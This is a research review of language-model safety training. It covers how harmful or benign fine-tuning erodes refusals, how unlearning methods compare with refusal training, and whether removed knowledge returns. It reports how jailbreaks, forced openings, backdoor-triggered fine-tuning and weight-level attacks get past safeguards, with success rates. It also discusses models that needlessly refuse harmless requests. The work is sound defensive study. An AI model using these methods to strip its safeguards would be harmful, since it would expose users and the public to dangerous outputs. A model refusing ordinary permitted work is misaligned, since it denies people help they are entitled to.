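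The evidence that matters is therefore the intervention on GPT-2, which brought back the old behaviour without retraining. It is unclear how far this result carries over to the largest models. Their post-training is far longer and often includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could reorganise more of the network. But they also have more capacity to keep old material alongside new behaviour. We can't infer much about which effect is stronger from leftover swearing in a model with 355 million parameters.

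### Refusal features and the training method

Earlier studies have traced refusal in chat models to a few directions in the activations. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether different training methods produce different refusal directions. They used three methods to teach the pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: supervised fine-tuning on plain replies, supervised fine-tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference optimization method that needs no reference model.

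In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the pre-trained model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning produced a refusal signal that built up gradually through the layers. The other two methods produced a signal in Qwen with a clear peak in the middle layers.

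The methods also affected the models' behaviour differently. ORPO made Gemma hardest to attack, with adversarial prompts succeeding 3.4% of the time, compared with 38.6% after training with reasoning and 44.2% after plain fine-tuning. Training with reasoning led to the least over-refusal. That version refused 0.8% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 31.6% for ORPO and 36.0% for plain fine-tuning.

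Nguyen and colleagues attribute the internal differences to the training objective. This is fair when comparing plain fine-tuning with training with reasoning, but less so for ORPO, because ORPO needs pairs of replies and they trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts. The base model also mattered. Pushing activations towards refusal hardly affected Gemma's score on general-knowledge questions, but it cut Llama's score from 35.5% to zero after plain fine-tuning. Llama's internal representation of refusal seems to overlap with that of its general knowledge.

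These measurements are also somewhat noisy. Two runs of the same trained Gemma model gave different classifications for 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The study left out reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, so it is a poor guide to models whose developers rely on that method.

### How quickly fine-tuning undoes refusal

If safety training mostly masks a capability, a little more training might be enough to unmask it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps can't have taught the model much about the subjects of the requests, so it must have known most of that already. The result is also further evidence that the size of an update is a poor guide to how much it changes a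 model's behaviour.

The first few tokens changed the most, because a compliant opening was very improbable in the chat model and so produced large gradients.

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training in some cases, but the effect depended heavily on the model and the task. Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 23.4% of harmful requests after it was trained to summarise dialogues, and to 15.4% after it was trained to write database queries. Training on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. Gemma 7B started at 1.8% and never rose above 2.9% after training on the same three tasks.

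### Restraining the first tokens

If safety depends so much on the opening of a reply, protecting the opening should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a new loss for fine-tuning. For the token at position t, let q be the probability that the aligned model gave it before fine-tuning and p the probability that the model gives it now. The loss for that token is

−(2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log( p / q ) )

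This loss looks like the DPO loss applied to one token at a time, with a separate βₜ for each position. For each token, its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2σ( −βₜ log( p / q ) ), where p is the token's probability under the model being fine-tuned and q is its probability under the original aligned model. The multiplier starts at 1, when p equals q, and shrinks as p rises above q. A larger βₜ makes it shrink faster.

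Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times more likely than it was before fine-tuning, its gradient is at 48% of normal strength in the first position, 2% in positions two to five and 89% later in the reply. Learning has then practically stopped in positions two to five, but the model can still learn almost everything about a new task except a new way to begin its replies.

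For Llama 2, the attack success rates after fine-tuning were:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Restrained first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

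The restraint barely lowered performance on two of the harmless tasks. It reduced accuracy on mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%, perhaps because the first few words matter more in a solution than in a summary.

This defence suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company chooses the loss. Someone with the weights would use the ordinary loss. Despite the low rates, the model may still have learned the harmful answers, because training on their later tokens was almost unhindered. A forced opening could well have drawn them out. The result is some of the best evidence that Llama 2's safety was shallow, because holding five tokens in place preserved most of it.

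### Why harmless training erodes refusal

The first-token account explains why harmful examples work so fast, but it is less obvious why fine-tuning a model to summarise dialogues should make it more willing to help with crimes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons besides shallow alignment: safety may depend on a small share of the weights, the new data may resemble the safety data, or the model may return towards its pre-trained state (elasticity).

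Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions in weight space. Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, and its path can bend toward these directions. A random update would almost entirely miss them. With 100 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, only about one part in 30 million of its squared length would lie in those directions on average.

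A toy model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even if it doesn't affect it at first. Let x be a weight that matters for the new task and y one that matters for safety, and suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, with c > 0. At the start, both weights are zero and only a change in x reduces the loss, so training doesn't change y and a check at that point would find no damage. Once x has grown, increasing y also reduces the loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

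Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for the early part of training. They call the loss of safety structurally inevitable, but the proof depends on certain conditions, including that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. They could not measure this bend in a real model because it would take too much computation. Their experiments, on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, support the assumption that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. They also scored how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, though it missed a set of ordinary instructions chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. The score did not work for LoRA, which uses fewer resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Calculating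 the score also requires the finished weights, so developers can use it to flag a damaged model before testing, but not to predict the damage before training.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater erosion in larger models. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. A version with extra safety training on 256 examples went from 0% to 85.7%, and one with about 10,000 safety examples went from 0% to 59.6%. Qwen2.5 7B did about as badly. Gradients that conflict with safety make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it, although an earlier explanation attributed the damage to a few unusual examples with such gradients. When Guo and colleagues used the 100 least conflicting examples by one measure, attack success rates were still between 52% and 55%.

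However, this training also cut Llama's score on a broad four-choice knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, almost a third of its margin over guessing. Training with LoRA on 100 examples of the same data barely changed the knowledge score and lowered Llama's attack success rate to 2.4%. After 5,000 examples, the attack success rate was 44.8% in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. A developer who adapts a model lightly therefore runs a much smaller risk than the headline figures suggest, though the risk grows with the amount of training.

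Guo and colleagues attribute the erosion to a routing failure, in which the model still recognises a harmful request but its late layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence is curvature, a measure of how sensitive refusal is to changes in the weights. Extra safety training lowered it about a hundredfold across most layers, and fine-tuning then raised it elevenfold in one part of the last layer. These results are hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' theory, in which an aligned model's safety has sharp curvature from the beginning. They may also be partly an artefact of how Guo and colleagues compute curvature. They use the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which is small when the model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. Curvature would therefore rise after fine-tuning whatever had caused the loss of refusals.

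Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with the safe model's restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal. But hardly any computation comes after the final layer, so this swap would work wherever in the network the damage was.

After fine-tuning on the 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%. Just starting the reply with an apology cut it from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. Guo and colleagues take both results as signs that the model's internal knowledge of harm was intact. The apology result is weak evidence that safety training had survived, because Qi and colleagues got a similar drop in a pre-trained model that had had no safety training. Measurements from inside the network are more persuasive. In the fine-tuned Llama, a refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers,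 but a compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. The title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) states a matching result, that a simple classifier can still pick out harmful requests from the activations of a model that has become worse at refusing them.

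## Whether unlearning harmful outputs protects better than training refusals

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its knowledge of how to answer harmful requests. Unlearning targets the harmful answers themselves. In a direct comparison on two small models, unlearning stopped most of the attacks that plain refusal training let through. DPO did about as well with one setting and much worse with another, so how strongly a method suppresses harmful answers seems to matter more than whether it counts as unlearning.

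### Why aim at the replies

The case for unlearning is that attack prompts vary far more than the harmful replies they seek. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in the hidden states (the activations at a given layer) of Llama 3.1 8B. Plain harmful requests produced similar hidden states, which may be why learning to refuse some of them carries over to others. Wrapping the same requests in attack prompts moved the hidden states into new clusters, where refusal training worked much less well. The hidden states of harmful replies formed a group separate from those of harmless replies.

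*Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the similar idea that different answers to one harmful question have much in common, so making a model forget one should also make it less able to produce the others.

An older use of unlearning is to remove private or copyrighted text from a model, which should then behave as if it had never been trained on that text. Safety researchers usually apply a weaker test, checking only whether the model still gives harmful replies. A model can pass this test while retaining all the information it had before.

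### Gradient ascent and its collapse

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the log-probability of the unwanted text. Its push on a token grows as the token's probability falls, so it pushes hardest on tokens the model is already very unlikely to produce. These unnecessary updates damage whatever else depends on the same weights.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The model's general ability soon fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got rapidly worse. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied between tasks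 with no clear pattern.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is the DPO loss without the preferred reply. If q is the reference model's probability for the unwanted reply and p is the new model's, the loss is

(2/β) log( 1 + (p/q)^β )

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

2p^β / ( p^β + q^β )

This multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the reply becomes less likely. Once the reply is a thousand times less likely than at the start, the multiplier is about 0.67 with β = 0.1 and 0.06 with β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

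On TOFU, NPO combined with training on the remaining authors was the only method that made the model convincingly forget 10% of the authors while keeping most of its ability. Newer methods have since overtaken NPO. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports average scores of up to 0.70 for newer methods on a benchmark about forgetting news articles, compared with 0.63 to 0.64 for NPO variants and 0.56 to 0.59 for gradient ascent.

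These benchmarks test whether a model forgets particular texts, and success on them doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that a version of NPO that used no safe examples did not work well on its jailbreak tests, even after much tuning, and leaves that method out of its results.

### Losses that act on hidden states

Other methods ignore the probability of the text and change what the network computes while reading or writing it. Let h be the new model's hidden state at some layer and h₀ the original model's. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimises

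|h − cu|² on harmful text, plus α|h − h₀|² on harmless text

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving the model's processing of harmless text. When a harmful subject comes up, the later layers receive noise instead of the signal they normally use.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU alongside a set of four-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge. An early version of RMU pushed hidden states towards those of a novice in the subject instead of towards a random direction. This version cut the biology score of Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Zephyr's general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An earlier gradient-ascent method by Yao and colleagues left the biology score at 59.5% and cut the general knowledge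 score to 45.2%.

A model that scores near chance after unlearning may still have the knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, RMU distorts the model's internal states for every later token, so the model must still be able to recognise the concept.

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, need no target direction. Their loss is

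max( 0, cos(h, h₀) ) on harmful replies, plus |h − h₀| on harmless text

with weights that shift towards the second term during training. The cosine similarity starts at 1, and the first term stops pushing when it reaches zero. By then the new state no longer points in the old direction at all, so later layers have little to work with. The training data need some care, because a model that refuses a request never enters the states that the loss is supposed to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful replies.

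In Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of forced openings from 84.9% to 3.3%. The average success rate over ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than 1%. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on another, the protection worked best if the two were closely related. They limited their claims to conversations with a single user turn.

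"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" describes its method as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but one of its own experiments suggests that most of the benefit is available without changing the model's weights. In that experiment, a small classifier monitored the original model's hidden states and stopped any reply that looked harmful. Across five conditions, this cut Llama 3's average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, and the two defences refused the same share of ordinary requests. The classifier had an easier test, however, because the attackers didn't know about it.

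Later in 2024, Schwinn reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that stronger attacks on these models' internal representation of the input achieved 100% success. These attacks require a copy of the weights.

### Refusing and staying useful

Training a model to avoid harmful replies does not teach it what to write instead. Zhang and colleagues' Safe Unlearning method combines an NPO-style loss on harmful replies with supervised losses on refusals and ordinary conversations. Without the refusal loss, the models responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Llama's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10 when the loss on ordinary conversations was removed, although its general knowledge barely changed.

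Later methods use similar combinations. *JPU* (2026) trains refusals, pulls hidden states towards those of safe replies and penalises the loss of ordinary skills. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method that splits DPO into refusal training and targeted unlearning.

Eraser, the method of Lu and colleagues, uses gradient ascent but stops it once forgetting reaches a threshold. Training then continues on refusals and on questions about subjects mentioned in the harmful text, such as the legitimate uses of a chemical. This gives the model a chance to recover what gradient ascent damaged.

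Lu and colleagues also ran a control in which they applied gradient ascent to random strings of tokens, which contain no harmful knowledge. The success rate of a role-play attack on Llama 2 still fell from 19.6% to 5.4%. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also fell, from 63.6% to 61.7%, and Lu and colleagues suggest that a model worse at following instructions is also worse at following harmful ones. When they added the terms that protect refusals and general ability, the attack succeeded 19.0% of the time with random strings. With real harmful text and the same terms, it succeeded 0.6% of the time and general accuracy was intact. In this model, the protection therefore came from unlearning harmful text rather than from general damage, but a low attack success rate is poor evidence of that unless general ability has also held up.

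### The head-to-head comparison

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang and colleagues compared six defences on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, trained on a random half and kept the other half for testing. Each training request came with one refusal and one harmful reply, and the training data included no attack prompts. All the models also trained on 1,000 ordinary conversations. They ran DPO twice, once with a large β and once with a small one.

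The table gives the results for Llama. The attack success rates and perplexities are for the 100 unseen requests, and the last column is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Direct request | Hand-written attacks | Attacks written by another model | Forced opening | Perplexity of harmful replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
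| Ordinary conversations only | 25% | 67.8% | 80% | 87% | 1.71 | 4.0% |
| Refusals | 17% | 54.3% | 69% | 88% | 1.74 | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 0% | 24.1% | 48% | 12% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 0% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 0% | 33,700 | 11.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 3.9% | 7% | 0% | 1,760,000 | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 15% | 0% | 589,000 | 29.6% |

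Refusal training made no difference to forced openings, while all three unlearning methods and the stronger DPO stopped them completely. Two kinds of automated search for attack prompts succeeded 68% and 78% of the time after refusal training, but no more than 11% of the time after unlearning or the stronger DPO. General knowledge stayed within about a percentage point of its original level under every method.

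The results for Mistral were similar. Forced openings succeeded 85% of the time after refusal training and at most 3% of the time after any other method, including the weaker DPO. Zhang and colleagues also tested refusal training and Safe Unlearning on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Forced openings succeeded 76% to 91% of the time after refusal training and never after Safe Unlearning. The advantage therefore didn't shrink over this range of sizes, though even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

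### Weak and strong suppression

The two DPO models in the table were trained with the same loss on the same data, but one gave harmful replies to 12% of forced openings and the other to none. The second model used a smaller β, which makes DPO's training signal fade later, so training could suppress the harmful replies much further. Safe Unlearning's forgetting term is half of the DPO loss, so it isn't surprising that its results were close to the second model's.

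Critics of preference training are right that it can leave harmful replies easy to elicit, as the weaker DPO did, but doing better does not require a separate kind of training. Zhang and colleagues themselves count DPO as an unlearning method when it lowers the probability of harmful replies far enough.

Perplexity is only a rough guide to how unlikely harmful replies must become. With the weaker DPO, it rose only from 1.71 to 2.2, yet forced openings succeeded far less often. That rise would make a 200-token reply about 10²² times less likely, and much of the change may fall just after the opening. Among the stronger methods, higher perplexity did not reliably mean better protection. On Llama, RMU had much lower perplexity than Safe Unlearning, but attacks written by another model succeeded less often against RMU.

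### How unlearning spreads to unseen harms

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that unlearning also protected against unseen requests, which they call a ripple effect. A model that unlearns replies about theft, for example, may also stop giving replies about bombs. In one unseen harmful reply, the probability of an incriminating word fell from 51% to about 0.004%.

They give two reasons. The first is that harmful replies sit close together in the model's hidden states, so making some less likely also makes nearby ones less likely. The second is that harmful replies share material, since many crimes involve the same steps, such as using false identity documents, and many harmful replies begin with the same agreeable phrases. On one unseen harmful request, the probability of starting with "Here" fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion after unlearning. On a harmless question about business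 etiquette, it fell only from 0.934 to 0.928.

Unlearning therefore acts partly on the first tokens of a reply, as ordinary safety training does. But attacks that forced those opening tokens still failed, so unlearning must also have changed the later part of the replies.

The etiquette example also shows that the model learned to avoid certain words in certain contexts rather than forgetting them. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on the same knowledge as the unlearned replies, such as questions about legal uses of a technology that criminals also use. Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. This is good for users, but it means that much of the underlying knowledge remained.

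The perplexities support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed among them at random would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Circuit breakers and Safe Unlearning raised perplexity on harmful replies well above that. A model that had never learned the dangerous facts would have a far lower perplexity, because it could still predict the grammar and common words of a harmful reply. These models give the actual next token less probability than chance would, so they are avoiding the replies, and something in them must still distinguish those replies from other text. They therefore fail the strict standard of behaving like a model that never saw the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues likewise found that very large changes on the unwanted text did not indicate good forgetting.

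### Attacks that still worked

The most successful attacks on the strongly suppressed models used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. They worked on 7% to 15% of unseen requests in Llama. Success rates were higher in Mistral, at 19% with circuit breakers, 25% with the stronger DPO, 26% with Safe Unlearning and 52% with RMU.

Zhang and colleagues found that the failures often involved open-ended requests, such as a request for a persuasive article that plays down a genocide. Such an article can mislead readers in many different ways, whereas instructions for building a particular weapon have to contain much the same steps whoever writes them. The original argument for unlearning was that harmful replies overlap, but replies to these open-ended requests don't overlap much.

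A further test on 240 requests from 16 risk categories found two other weaknesses in unlearning. Some harms are implicit, such as a biased ranking of job candidates, and involve no particular dangerous knowledge. Others depend on the developer's policy or the user's purpose, so the same reply may be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Unlearning is better suited to dangerous instructions than to prejudice or misuse of ordinary information.

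### The cost to harmless requests

The stronger DPO made Llama refuse 35.6% of the harmless requests that look suspicious, and Safe Unlearning made it refuse 29.6%. Developers would find either figure hard to accept. Circuit breakers gave similar protection against forced openings, but with them Llama refused 5.2% of these harmless requests, close to the 4.4% it refused after plain refusal training.

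Training on refusal examples may lead a model to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request, but this cannot fully explain why models refuse these requests. DPO and Safe Unlearning use refusal examples and circuit breakers do not, yet Mistral refused 10.0% of these requests with circuit breakers and 7.2% with Safe Unlearning. Circuit breakers also tend to produce nonsense when they activate, so a count of refusals may miss some spoiled answers.

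Zou and colleagues had included XSTest, the same set of suspicious-looking requests, in their harmless training examples. Zhang and colleagues adapted the public code but mention only ordinary conversations as harmless data, so their 5.2% probably comes from a fair test. When Zou and colleagues tested Llama 3 on everyday requests they had not trained on, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Including suspicious-looking harmless requests in training should reduce needless refusals with any of these methods. Lu and colleagues trained on questions about the people and objects named in harmful replies, and Eraser's refusal rate on harmless questions about harmful topics was then only 0.66 percentage points higher than the original Llama 2's.

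### Whether refusal training had a fair chance

The refusal training in this comparison was weak. The refusal-trained Llama still complied with 16% of the direct requests in its own training set, down from 20% without the refusals. Its training data had only 100 refusals among 1,000 ordinary conversations, and fine-tuning on ordinary data can erode safety. The undefended baseline was also trained on those conversations, so its 87% is not the rate for the model Meta released. RMU and circuit breakers change only part of the network, which may have reduced this erosion.

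Refusal training can be made much more effective. Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which unlearns nothing, cut the success rate of forced openings against Llama 2 to under 5%. Lu and colleagues compared Eraser with a model trained to refuse actual attack prompts. Persuasive rewriting, which was new to that model, succeeded against it 13.7% of the time on a standard set of requests, compared with 67.3% for the original model and 8.8% for Eraser. On a second set with new wording, the gap widened to 18.0% for the refusal-trained model and 8.2% for Eraser. Unlearning still protected better, but by a much smaller margin than in Zhang and colleagues' table. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes refusal training further by teaching a model to give a disguised harmful request the same refusal it gives the plain version.

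Two features of the test also favoured unlearning. The unseen requests came from the same benchmark as the training requests, so they were new examples of familiar kinds of harm. The replies used to measure perplexity came from the same uncensored model that wrote the harmful training replies, so some of the rise in perplexity may reflect that model's style. The attack success rates don't have the second problem, because they depend on what the defended model writes. But most of them were measured on only 100 requests, so a result of 0% does not rule out occasional failures.

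### Later comparisons

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, found a similar order on three older models. Their method finds the feed-forward layers that contribute most to a harmful word, then edits them while limiting how much harmless associations change. Against one set of attack prompts, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 71.5% of the time after refusal training, 24.5% after DPO and 7.9% after SafeLLM. DPO had raised the perplexity of harmful replies to 6.7 million, so high perplexity did not reliably prevent them. Li and colleagues call the forgetting irreversible, but resistance to prompts can't establish that, since further training might bring the replies back.

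An unlearning method that works for dangerous knowledge may not work for other harms. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reports that an RMU-style loss reduced abusive language by only 2% to 3%, while a loss that targeted a separate toxicity direction at each of several layers reduced it by 6% to 24%. For dangerous knowledge, the paper's adjusted version of RMU outscored the original on three of four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adjusted version scored zero, on a scale that drops to zero when general knowledge is no better than guessing.

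The clearest contrary result comes from *Exclusive Unlearning* by Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026). They adapted four models with one to seven billion parameters to medical use and compared several ways of keeping them safe. After gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples, direct requests never succeeded, but attack prompts still worked 21% to 42% of the time. After DPO on the same number of preference pairs, attack prompts worked less often on every model, at 3% to 29%. With Eraser, their success rate ranged from under 1% on one model to about 45% on another.

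Zhang and colleagues had used 400 times fewer harmful examples and got much stronger protection, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Sasaki and colleagues' plain version used gradient ascent instead of NPO and did not train the model to write refusals, and either choice could have weakened the protection. The medical training could have weakened it too, since on its own it made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

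Sasaki and colleagues' own method avoids the need to list harms. It samples text from the model and trains the model to make that text less likely, which pushes its predictions towards giving every token the same probability. It also trains the model on the one domain it has to keep. When the predictions are close to uniform, the software returns a fixed refusal. Attack prompts then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in the medical models, which answered medical questions about as well as models trained only on the medical data. The model loses nearly all its other abilities. That may be acceptable in a medical assistant, but Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to a general-purpose model.

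## Why unlearned outputs can return and which kinds of removal last

A model can stop giving an answer when prompted and still hold the information behind it. Retraining tests suggest this usually happens when developers try to unlearn something a model picked up in pre-training. Networks that never learned the information, because developers filtered the training data or trained a fresh network to copy an unlearned one, have resisted relearning it the longest. Even these networks can relearn it with enough retraining.

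### When information counts as removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and imagine a copy whose training text said 1949 instead. If unlearning has removed the fact, the two sets of weights should no longer differ in any predictable way. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

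I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Prompting can't establish that a model meets this standard, because nobody can try every prompt. Retraining the model on the unlearned facts is a stronger test, but if the model then answers correctly, it may just have relearned them. Earlier researchers measured how quickly the answers came back, but they had no clear threshold for what counted as too quick.

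### The held-out-facts test

To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger use facts that are independent of one another, so knowing some doesn't help the model guess the rest. They unlearn the whole set, retrain the model on four fifths of it and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so if they return, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

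The test mainly used Llama 3 8B. It covered three sets of facts from pre-training: the years of major 20th-century events, facts from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and facts from the WMDP questions on hazardous subjects, with overlapping questions removed. The model first had to learn a fourth set, random birthdays for invented people, through fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The main results cover only models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material.

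The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method.

This recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-choice questions. A model that had lost all the tested information would still score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. After subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores, the unlearned model has regained about 79% of the original's above-chance score, so most of the information was still in the model after unlearning.

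When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the historical dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore can't be the main reason the facts survive.

The researchers also checked that the test could detect information they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. If each fact were hidden in a different place, retraining on some might not recover the others, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence of removal than a high rate is of hiding. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

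### Facts added by fine-tuning

The invented birthdays were much easier to remove. Their recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but stayed high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% means very little was left. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind.

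Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference in two models that handle both images and text. They taught the models invented faces and landmarks by fine-tuning, then used NPO with identical settings to unlearn both the invented cases and real ones known from pre-training. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed during the first pass through the data, while the pre-trained knowledge declined much more slowly.

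They also offer a theoretical reason. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge at no cost to anything else by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. No such earlier version exists for knowledge from pre-training. If the model's score on the target knowledge has to fall by γ, its score on other knowledge must fall by at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

K can be read as a limit on how much the target score changes per unit of movement in the weights, so lowering the score by γ requires moving the weights a distance of at least γ/K. The other two constants, μ and ε₀, would then describe how performance elsewhere declines with that distance. With K = 1, μ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.05, a fall of 0.5 in the target score lowers performance elsewhere by at least 0.025, and a fall of 1 lowers it by at least 0.15. The minimum decline therefore grows faster than the amount of forgetting. The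 result depends on assumptions about how the scores vary with the weights, which real networks may not satisfy.

Many benchmarks test the easier case of removing newly taught facts. Six of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed teach a model new facts and then test whether they can be removed. So does TOFU, the set of invented authors on which NPO did well. Success on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned in pre-training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how harmless training revives unlearned knowledge, but it likewise covers only knowledge that fine-tuning had installed.

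Chew and colleagues also recommend testing on questions not used for unlearning. After RMU, one model's accuracy on new picture questions about the unlearned subjects fell from 74.9% to 4.5%, but its accuracy on text-only questions fell only from 79.9% to 74.1%. Testing with pictures alone would have made the unlearning look almost completely successful.

### What unrelated training reawakens

Training on something else can bring back unlearned knowledge that is still in the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the weights. Each network learned to recognise a logical formula made of clauses, such as "inputs 1, 5, 9 and 12 are all on". The first layer's weights show which clauses the network has learned, so the researchers could look there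 for traces of a clause after unlearning it.

Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognising the target clause but left its pattern in the weights almost unchanged. Further training on the other clauses alone restored recognition in 46% of runs. After another method, which subtracts the weight changes that learning a concept produces, the same training restored recognition in 83% of runs. A new network trained to imitate the old one without the target clause lacked the original pattern, and training on other clauses never restored it.

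Nearly all the movement of the weights during recovery was along the line that unlearning had followed. If the weights had drifted at random until the clause happened to work again, only about 42% of the movement's length would have been along that line, on average, for a clause with four inputs. The measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement, but the return of the clause suggests that the weights were moving back. Kodama and colleagues propose that relearning the remaining clauses also favours the network's original way of encoding the missing one. It is not yet known whether the same explanation holds for language models, which are vastly larger.

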